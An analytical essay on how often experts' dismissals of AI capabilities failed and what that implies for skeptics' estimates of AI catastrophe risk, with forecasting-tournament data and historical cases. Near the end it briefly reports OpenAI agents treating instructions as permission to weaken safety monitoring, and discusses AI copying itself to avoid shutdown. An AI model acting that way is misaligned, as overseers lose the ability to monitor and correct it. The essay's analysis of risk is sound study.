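Hubert Dreyfus was wrong about chess, but chess was only one part of his 1965 attack on AI. He argued that people use context to resolve the many ambiguities in language and recognize objects largely without conscious reasoning, and that the programs of the day could do neither. He also noticed a cycle in which early success led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. Armstrong and colleagues think he was right on these points, and for the right reasons. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics but came to the same view after reading the original report.

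Muehlhauser adds that when Dreyfus wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", he often meant a computer programmed with the methods of his time, mainly hand-written rules for manipulating symbols. On that reading, his claim about language dismissed only those methods, and it has held, because nobody ever produced good general translation or conversation from such rules. His forecast about chess was still wrong on that reading, because Deep Blue won with search and hand-written formulas. His conclusion that nothing could be done directly toward intelligent machines, and that the long-run hope lay in non-digital machines, was also wrong, because neural networks handle context and ambiguity on ordinary digital chips.

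In 1965 a sensible reader would have trusted the AI researchers over Dreyfus. Four leading scientists had proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference that gave AI its name, and they thought ten people could make "a significant advance" in two months on problems such as language and abstraction. Armstrong and colleagues call their expectations very wrong, although the promise of an advance on "one or more" problems is so modest that it is hard to refute. They also point out that the proposal was careful and its backers were the best experts available, while Dreyfus was an outsider. But Dreyfus's success does not mean that outsiders generally do better. The librarian Mortimer Taube, whom few people remember, attacked AI in a 1961 book that, according to Muehlhauser, seems to argue that machine learning is impossible while admitting that programs had learned to play checkers.

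Some insiders were careful too. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the Dartmouth organizers, wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve cells "within the next decade or two", barring a breakthrough in brain science. His forecast held. Two years earlier he had suggested that recognizing patterns and translating languages might need a machine in which no single component has a job that is easy to describe. This describes neural networks fairly well, except that programmers now simulate them on standard hardware.

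The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. He wrote that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". He thought practical automation and the study of the brain were worthwhile, but that the attempt to link them by building general-purpose robots was failing. One reason he gave was the combinatorial explosion. If a program must choose among ten actions at each step, there are 1,000 possible three-step plans and a trillion possible twelve-step plans, so a method that works on a toy problem can be useless on a real one.

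Lighthill looked about 25 years ahead, and he was right about robots for that period. In 1998 no robot could do a range of ordinary jobs in an unfamiliar building. He was a less reliable guide to the longer term, because programs such as AlphaGo later used learned judgment to search only a tiny part of an enormous number of possibilities. The British government used his report to justify ending support for AI at all but two universities, so British failures after 1973 are weak evidence that he was right. But American researchers kept much of their funding and did not build such a robot either.

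Skeptics were right again in the 1980s. Companies were buying "expert systems", programs that applied rules collected from specialists, and Japan had started a ten-year project to build intelligent computers. In 1984 a writer for *Fortune* predicted that systems that routinely outperform human experts would be much rarer than "the hoopla suggests". At a conference that year, AI researchers warned of an "AI winter" if expectations stayed so high. The market for expert systems shrank within a few years, and the Japanese project ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals.

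### Driving, where both sides were wrong

In March 2004, the year Levy and Murnane published their remark about the left turn, the US defense research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across a desert. The best one covered less than eight miles of a course of about 140, so doubt was reasonable at first. But five vehicles finished a similar course in 2005. In 2007, three years after the two economists had found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules, DARPA had robot cars turn left across moving traffic on a closed military base.

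The optimists then made the opposite mistake and promised self-driving cars too early. In 2013 Nissan promised to sell several self-driving models by 2020. In 2016 Ford announced a car without a steering wheel or pedals, for use in taxi services in 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. None of this happened on time. Waymo did have a small public service in the suburbs of Phoenix by the end of 2020, with nobody in the driver's seat. Rodney Brooks, who had set out to correct such promises, was right about the early years but expected the delay to last longer than it did.

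Both groups treated making a left turn across traffic as nearly the same thing as driving dependably. Levy and Murnane thought the turn was the obstacle, and the companies thought that once cars could make it, the rest would follow quickly. Suppose that half a million taxi rides a week each include two of these turns. Cars that made 99.9% of them safely would still get about 1,000 a week wrong. Most of the work after 2007 went into rare events, such as a police officer waving cars through a red light, each a small problem that a demonstration can leave out.

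By late 2026 Waymo's cars handled ordinary city driving in the areas it serves. Sataua reported Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The cars still sometimes need advice from remote staff. After California barred them from freeways, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. No company offers a car that can drive itself wherever a competent person could.

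| Claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Levy and Murnane, 2004: it is hard to imagine finding the rules for a left turn across traffic | None | Refuted |
| Nissan, 2013: several self-driving models on sale | 2020 | Refuted, not done since |
| Ford, 2016: a taxi without a steering wheel | 2021 | Refuted, not done by Ford since |
| Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Refuted, not done since |
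| Skeptics generally: cars will never drive everywhere without human help | None | Open |

### What a list of failures can show

People remember striking failures and forget ordinary successes, and this selection effect distorts the apparent track record. Suppose experts have made 400 dismissals and 40 of them failed, a failure rate of 10%. Someone compiles a list of famous dismissals. It includes 30 of the 40 failures, because they are funny, but only 2 of the 360 that held, because a correct prediction that no machine would do something by 1980 makes a dull story. Failures then make up 30 of the list's 32 entries, or 94%.

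In this example, a failure has a 75% chance of getting onto the list and a success has a chance of about 0.56% (2/360), so failures are 135 times as likely to be included. The true odds of failure are 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 135 gives odds of 15 to 1 on the list. The next table uses the same chances of inclusion with different true failure rates.

| True failure rate | Failure rate on the list |
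|---|---|
| 2% | 73% |
| 10% | 94% |
| 50% | 99% |

Lists of selected examples look almost the same whether experts are wrong half the time or a tenth of the time. Estimating the true failure rate from a list requires knowing how much more likely failures are than successes to be included, which nobody knows. If failures were 15 times as likely to be included, a list of 30 failures and 2 successes would imply a true failure rate of 50%. A list can still show that confident experts are sometimes badly wrong and which kinds of reasoning failed, but not how often they fail.

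Collections of broken promises have the same fault. For any one task and deadline, the promise and the dismissal are opposites, so exactly one of them is right. When David Levy won his chess bet, the same game proved John McCarthy's forecast wrong. If experts had made both kinds of claim about the same tasks and deadlines, 94% of the dismissals and 94% of the promises could not both have failed. Yet someone could easily compile two lists that seem to show that they did, and people who argue about AI tend to cite one or the other.

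Claims without a deadline also bias the record, because events can refute a "never" but cannot confirm it, while the reverse is true of an "eventually". If half of 100 predictions that machines will never do a given task are true, and machines achieve 2% of the remaining possible tasks each year, then after 50 years about 32 of the predictions will have been refuted and 68 will still be open. Someone who counts only the settled cases will report that every prediction failed, even though half of the original 100 were true. Counting how many predictions were still standing after 10, 20 and 50 years would be fairer.

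### What a fair sample would need

To find out how often experts' dismissals fail, a researcher would have to choose forecasts by a rule that does not depend on the outcome, such as including every forecast in one journal over twenty years or every answer to a survey. Each forecast would need a deadline, a probability and a criterion for judging whether it came true, and the judges should not know who made it. The sample should include promises as well as dismissals. The analysis should treat forecasts that share a premise as related, because they tend to fail together.

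No existing collection has all of this. The forecasting tournaments have the best criteria and scoring, but only a handful of the XPT's AI questions can be scored so far, and the LEAP panel's forecasts are mostly too recent. Michie's survey is old enough, but he gave respondents broad ranges of years to choose from and didn't ask for probabilities.

The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues comes closest to avoiding the problem of selected examples, since they fixed the tasks and the list of researchers beforehand. Its main weaknesses are the low response rate and the disputes over whether machines have done some of the tasks. The early check that found no general bias toward pessimism used medians, which don't show how the most confident skeptics did.

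The individual answers could reveal more. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed periods such as ten years, and the ten-year period ended in 2026. Someone with the raw data could take every answer of 5% or less for that period and count how many of those tasks machines have since done. If the researchers were well calibrated, machines should have done no more than about one in twenty.

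## How much weight expert skepticism about AI risk deserves

People who collect failed dismissals often argue that if experts were wrong to say that machines would never translate or hold a conversation, nobody should relax when experts say that AI won't cause a catastrophe. By catastrophe they usually mean human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers.

The argument has three premises:

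1. Experts confidently ruled out capabilities that machines later acquired.
2. The same experts, or others with the same habits of thought, now rule out disaster.
3. Someone who badly misjudged what AI could do is a poor judge of how dangerous it is.

If all three are true, the experts' assurance deserves less weight. The first is true in many cases, though the selection effect makes it hard to tell how often. Whether the other two are true depends on who offers the assurance and why.

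### Clarke's law and the missing fire alarm

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke made this argument in 1962 with his first law, which holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, but "when he states that something is impossible, he is very probably wrong." In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Scott Alexander half-jokingly applied the law to Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley who was only 58 but had just written a book treating superintelligent AI as possible.

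Clarke's law is weak evidence because Clarke drew it from famous mistakes, and because a claim that something is possible has no date by which it can be proved wrong. Both sides in the debate about risk can also cite the law, since some distinguished scientists say an AI catastrophe is impossible and others say it is impossible to control a superintelligent machine.

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that experts would go on saying general AI was decades away until it was very close, because a problem feels decades away to anyone who can't yet see how to solve it. He also described a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky attributed the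 difference to fear of looking foolish. He said a fire alarm works because it makes leaving the building socially safe, and he thought no event would do the same for AI.

If he is right, the experts' statements carry almost no information. Suppose they call a technology distant 95% of the time when it is distant, and 90% of the time when it is only a few years off. A listener who started with a 10% chance that it was close should lower that to about 9.5% after hearing them. A listener who ignores the experts should stay at 10%, because discounting their assurance is not evidence that the technology is close.

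Yudkowsky's essay is also mostly about timing. He argued that people should start safety work before they know when general AI will come. He borrowed a comparison from Russell, that nobody would wait to prepare if astronomers saw an alien fleet due in thirty years. This argument is a reason to prepare whatever the odds of disaster.

One of Yudkowsky's own stories counts in the experts' favor. At a conference, he asked a panel of famous AI researchers for the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. Programs had recently scored 50 to 60%, and within months one reached about 70%. Yudkowsky guessed that the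 forecaster was getting nervous. But both predictions held, since programs were still at about 70% in early 2019 and reached 90% only later that year, and no robot could reliably put away dishes. Like David Levy with his chess bet, these experts did well when they had to name a task and a date.

### Rutherford, Wright and Fermi

In Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier called fears of an AI takeover a distraction. Russell's reply, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), gives his favorite example of a mistaken expert dismissal. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". The next day, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that the idea that overturns an authoritative "impossible" may come only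 hours later.

Rutherford's exact words are uncertain, and the reports differ in ways that affect how his dismissal should be judged. In the version that Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes from *The Times*, he called particular processes a "very poor and inefficient way of producing energy", which dismisses only those methods. The version in *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) is limited to "the means at present at our disposal" and present knowledge, so it describes the state of the art. A 1939 biography has him adding that scientists were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy to an extent that had commercial value, and this is the only version close to "never".

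He was right about the method. Two of his colleagues had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released a lot of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that accelerating them all took far more energy than the splits released. Szilard's idea avoided this problem because it needed only one neutron to start. If an atom split when it absorbed one neutron and released two, each of those could split another atom, and the number of splits would double at every step. After 80 doublings it would reach about 10²⁴, the number of atoms in nearly half a kilogram of uranium.

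Szilard had the idea within a day or so, but it took nine years to turn it into a working device. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalls that he had no such element in mind as he crossed the street. He first suspected beryllium, partly because of an error in the published mass of helium, and could interest almost nobody in the idea. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium splits, and the first reactor ran in December 1942.

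It is also unclear whether Rutherford believed what he said. The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction quotes, thinks Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and played down atomic energy on purpose. Badash and colleagues think he was probably irritated by wild speculation. They quote a private letter from around 1920 in which he told a worried friend, "I sleep quite soundly at nights." He had no obvious reason to pretend to a friend, but he wrote this more than a decade before the neutron was discovered and could have changed his mind later. If Jenkin is right, the story is a warning about experts who hide their fears rather than experts who misjudge a technology.

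Invention and Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* names Niels Bohr, Albert Einstein, Robert Millikan and I. I. Rabi among the physicists who agreed with Rutherford. They all knew the same experiments, so their errors are closer to one mistake than to five independent ones.

Yudkowsky's other two examples also look different in context. He cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. The source is a 1908 speech in which Wright recalled the remark and said he had distrusted himself as a prophet ever since. It was a private complaint made during a discouraging summer of glider tests, and he kept building aircraft.

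According to Yudkowsky, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts the conversation behind this figure. Fermi's first response to Szilard's idea was "Nuts!" When Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said that there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction, and then put it at 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Fermi's estimate was clearly off, but he was far from ruling out a chain reaction.

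Rabi objected to Fermi treating the number as small, not to the number itself. According to Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, Szilard described the same disagreement as one about what it meant to be conservative. Fermi thought it meant playing down the possibility that the reaction would work, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that it would and taking precautions. Fermi still agreed to run the experiments and led the team that built the first reactor. How an expert behaves under uncertainty may matter more than whether their first guess was too low.

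### Two skeptics who both say 1%

How much past errors about AI capability should count against a skeptic's low estimate of AI risk depends on how the skeptic reached that estimate. Let C be the arrival of AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and D the catastrophe. If only such an AI could cause it, then P(D) = P(C) × P(D | C), where P(D | C) is the chance of catastrophe once the capability exists. The next table shows three ways to reach a P(D) of 1%.

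| Skeptic | Chance of the capability | Chance of disaster given the capability | Risk now | Risk once the capability arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts the capability | 5% | 20% | 1% | 20% |
| In between | 25% | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Always expected the capability | 100% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

When the capability arrives, the first skeptic has to raise the estimate from 1% to 20%, while the last has learned nothing new and can consistently stay at 1%. Someone who hears only the original 1% estimate cannot tell which skeptic gave it.

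The capability in the table is the power to cause a catastrophe. Solving the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't demonstrate that power, but it can be evidence that AI will gain it. Suppose the first skeptic thinks AI would have a 50% chance of solving such a problem by 2026 if the dangerous capability is on its way, and a 5% chance if it is not. The solution then raises the skeptic's estimate of the chance of the capability from 5% to about 34%, and of the risk from 1% to about 7%.

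The second premise also covers habits of thought. Someone might have given the capability a 5% chance of arriving and disaster only a 1% chance even if it did. Once the capability arrives, this person's risk estimate becomes 1% by arithmetic alone. But an observer may suspect that both numbers came from a habit of expecting little to change.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that an expert habitually underestimates both AI's abilities and its dangers. If the expert does, capabilities the expert rates at 5% arrive 30% of the time, and the true risk given the capability is 20%. Otherwise, the expert's estimates of 5% for the capability and 1% for the risk given the capability are both right. When the capability arrives, the observer's probability that the expert has this habit rises from 10% to 40%, and the observer's estimate of the risk given the capability rises from 2.9%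 to 8.6%. Nearly all of this increase in estimated risk comes from the assumption that people who underestimate AI's abilities also underestimate its dangers, which can be tested at least roughly.

### What real skeptics relied on

Lanier gave two reasons for his skepticism in 2014. The first was that worrying about an AI in control of killer drones was "speculative", because no algorithm was good enough "for the time being". This was a claim only about present capability. The second was that the danger lies in the drone, whether teenagers, terrorists or a program controls it. Progress in AI weakens the first reason but not the second.

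Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning project, dismissed AI risk almost entirely because he thought it was far off. In a 2015 interview with *Wired*, he said a computer might turn evil hundreds of years from now, using some technology nobody had heard of, and compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. An expert who reasons this way should become much more concerned as the expected date gets closer. By 2023 Ng was making a different argument. He wrote in his newsletter that he had tried to get GPT-4 to destroy humanity, by giving it a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, and had failed. His test addressed the right question, how AI behaves once it has power, but a few refusals by one model are weak evidence of how later models will behave. He also still thought human-level AI was decades away.

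In *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity* (2016), Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, reported a survey of 80 fellows of the main American AI society. He had asked them when machines would be much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. None said within ten years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said in more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell soon replied that Etzioni had asked about timing, not about whether such a machine would be dangerous.

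The ten years ended in September 2026. The fellows' unanimous prediction of "not within ten years" was correct on a reasonable reading, since the definition included general wisdom and social skills. The answers of "never" and "more than 25 years" look much less likely to be right than they did.

Etzioni did something more useful in 2020 when he listed "canaries", achievements that would be early warnings of human-level AI. They included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and programs that set up their own learning problems. Robotaxis now work in several cities, and coding agents can prepare data and train a small model without help. Anyone who accepted his list should be more worried now than in 2020.

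Yann LeCun is harder to classify because he makes claims about both AI's capabilities and its motives. His failed forecast about objects on a pushed table was part of his broader view that language models are a dead end, which made danger from them seem remote. But he has long expected machines to surpass people eventually, and his main reason for calm concerns the motives those machines would have. In a 2019 essay for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do", a claim that benchmark scores don't test.

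LeCun's reassurance also assumes that AI systems will plan toward goals within limits set by their designers. He said in lectures in 2023 that language models can't be controlled in this way. Companies have since built their most capable agents out of language models, so his premises now give less reason for reassurance than they did then.

Among the skeptics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton have the least need to revise their views as AI improves. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because organizations adopt new tools slowly. They distinguish what a system can do from the power that people give it, and think ordinary controls such as audits, monitoring and limited permissions can keep people in charge. A proof of a famous conjecture by AI hardly affects this view. But they doubted that AI would become much better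 than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI clearly does either, they will have to revise part of their case. In an earlier essay, they argued that estimates of the probability of extinction, whether low or high, are too unreliable to guide policy.

| Skeptic | Reason based on capability | Reason based on behavior or control | Effect of recent progress |
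|---|---|---|---|
| Lanier, 2014 | No algorithm is good enough yet | The danger lies in the weapon | Removes the first reason |
| Ng, 2015 | Danger may be centuries away | None stated | Large |
| Ng, 2023 | Human-level AI is decades away | Current models refuse | Moderate |
| Etzioni, 2016 | Superintelligence is more than 25 years away | Little | Large |
| LeCun, 2019–2024 | Language models are a dead end | Machines need not want to dominate | Moderate |
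| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Adoption is slow | Ordinary controls work | Small so far |

### Does accuracy predict beliefs about risk?

If the same habit led people to underestimate both AI and danger, poor forecasters should give different odds of catastrophe from good ones. The XPT was partly designed to test this. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median domain expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups differed most about AI, where the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.38%.

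After the first 38 questions resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy with their beliefs about long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold systematically different views from the least accurate.

This counts against using the superforecasters' poor forecasts of AI progress to dismiss their low estimates of risk, and equally against using their good records on other subjects to justify trusting those estimates. The test probably would have detected a strong link, but it could have missed a modest one. With 169 people, chance can produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. A score based on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, and few of those questions were about AI.

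Before the tournament began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had described the basic difficulty, which is that feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are "elusive". Someone can predict next year's exam scores very well without having any insight into whether AI systems will follow their owners' instructions in 2060.

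The estimates may also depend on the format of the question. In a survey of the public accompanying the XPT, people gave estimates of the probability of extinction about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than in percentages. An employee of the institute thought experts and superforecasters would be less affected by the format, but nobody had tested them. The experts were also an unusual group, since about 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

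### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a spring 2023 project in which the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The eleven concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, and nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, argued online and met by video. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent a median of 31.

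The median concerned participant initially estimated a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and ended at 20%. The median skeptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. This small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

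These skeptics expected powerful AI to arrive. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the concerned group gave 88%. In the arithmetic above, nearly all of the gap between the groups is in P(D | C). Faster progress should therefore change their views much less than it should have changed Ng's in 2015.

They did disagree about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and doubted that anything could easily kill everyone. The concerned group started from what has happened to other large animals since humans arrived. The skeptics' starting point resembles the failed forecasts of AI progress, since the assumption that little will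 change also led the superforecasters to expect low scores in mathematics.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to find questions that would settle the dispute by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer, on average, to narrow the gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Questions about economic effects and progress in most capabilities were not expected to move either side much. People who had spent weeks on the problem therefore did not think that the usual evidence of surprising progress should change many minds about catastrophe.

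Readers drew opposite but reasonable lessons from the stalemate. One argued that if a long chain of reasoning fails to persuade careful people with good track records, it is probably weak. Another replied that the organizers had chosen these skeptics because they disagreed, so the fact that they stayed unconvinced is weaker evidence than it seems.

The two sides were closer on some other questions. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people miserable, and the concerned group gave 40%. Several skeptics also thought their own estimates were uncomfortably high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", which is similar to Rabi's answer to Fermi.

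### A capability that arrived early

In a rare case, biology experts estimated the danger of an AI capability before learning that it had arrived. In a 2025 study of AI and biological weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%. The median answer rose to 1.5% when the institute asked what the risk would be if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems.

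Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by about April 2025, according to tests by the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio. This is an example of the first row of the table above. By their own figures, the experts should now put the risk five times higher.

A later experiment suggests that AI's ability to answer hard questions about laboratory work was less dangerous than the experts had assumed, because it did little to help beginners do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomized trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks. Some could use the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of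 the others, a difference well within chance.

The trial does not rule out that AI helped. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the data are compatible with anything from slightly lowering a novice's chance of success at a typical task to more than doubling it. So few people in either group finished the core set of tasks that only a very large effect would have been visible there. The models are now well over a year old, and the trial did not include trained biologists, who might get more out of them.

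In this case, the experts underestimated how soon AI would pass the test, and they may have overestimated what passing it would mean. The two errors partly canceled out, so someone who looked only at the first would have become more alarmed than the later evidence justified.

### Aaronson's reversal

Scott Aaronson is one skeptic who decided that the evidence had gone against him. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, written a week after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier he and many colleagues thought it wildly implausible that a superintelligence would burst out of a hacker's basement and take over without warning. They said the time to panic would be when signs appeared, such as AI agents escaping containment and conspiring to hack websites, or AI solving the Millennium problems.

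Aaronson thinks that those signs have now appeared and that honesty requires him to react as he said he would. He objects to people who respond to each new achievement by naming another that would really worry them. He describes his position as the skeptical view of 2006, updated for 2026, and writes that Yudkowsky was right and he himself was wrong about the greatest challenge facing civilization.

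His reasoning is sound for the kind of skeptic he was, because he had based his doubts on certain events not having happened, and then they happened. The list comes from memory, so he may have made it more precise than it was, but his general view at the time is clear from his 2008 post, "The Singularity Is Far".

Aaronson does not give a probability of catastrophe, and he still sees enormous uncertainty about how things will go. He has no explanation for why he was wrong and writes that he will ask himself that question every day. Part of the old skeptical view has done well, because skeptics predicted that warnings would come before any takeover, and warnings came.

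The disagreement about those warnings supports Yudkowsky's point about fire alarms. In October 2026, ABC News reported that two OpenAI agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI said this might be harmless persistence. The skeptics in the 2023 debate had asked for stronger evidence, namely an independent finding that AI could copy itself and resist being turned off. Reasonable people can disagree about whether the incident is a sign of danger.

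### The record of predicted catastrophes

Skeptics can reply that people who predict disaster should face the same scrutiny. Nuclear physics again offers the best examples. In 1903 Rutherford playfully suggested that the right detonator might set off a wave of atomic disintegration that turned the whole Earth into helium. In 1922 the chemist Francis Aston called the release of atomic energy potentially the greatest achievement of the human race, but judged the probability that an experiment might detonate all the water on Earth "too remote to be considered seriously". Badash and colleagues quote both men. Aston was right that atomic energy could be released, and so far he has been right to dismiss the catastrophe.

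H. G. Wells, by contrast, was right about the technology but wrong about its consequences. As Szilard noted, Wells's 1913 novel put the discovery of artificial radioactivity in 1933, almost exactly when it happened. The novel also described atomic bombs and a world war that destroyed the major cities in 1956. Nuclear weapons did kill well over 100,000 people in two Japanese cities, so those who feared them were not foolish, but Wells's accuracy about the technology did not extend to his forecast that civilization would end.

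A group of experts can be right about one danger and wrong about another. Before the first nuclear test, physicists in the American weapons program worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, then correctly calculated that it would not. In 1954 their successors tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll and got about two and a half times the expected yield, because they had assumed one form of lithium would stay inert. The fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

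AI has a shorter record. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, but the danger from that model was small.

A record of failed doomsday predictions is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be left to score a correct prediction of extinction. The skeptics of 2023 put the probability of humanity reaching 2100 without an AI catastrophe at 99.88%, and the concerned group put it at 80%. Reaching 2100 safely would therefore favor the skeptics only slightly, by a ratio of about 1.25. Smaller disasters are more informative because people survive to check the forecasts.

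People who underestimate AI may also underestimate its use in defense. The same models that find security holes can help close them, and AI can monitor other AI systems for bad behavior. Warnings can also change what people do. The concerned participants recognized this when they lowered their estimates after politicians began to pay attention. In the biosecurity study, the median expert thought that screening synthetic DNA orders and putting safeguards on AI models would cut the yearly risk from 1.5% back to 0.4%.

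Rapid progress also leaves less time to build those defenses, and a safeguard that works on one generation of models may fail on the next. The skeptic who gave the capability a 5% chance, and disaster a 20% chance if it came, put the overall risk at 1%. If the capability arrives and better safeguards cut the danger in half, the risk is 10%, still ten times the original estimate. To get back to 1%, the safeguards would have to make disaster twenty times less likely than this skeptic had assumed.
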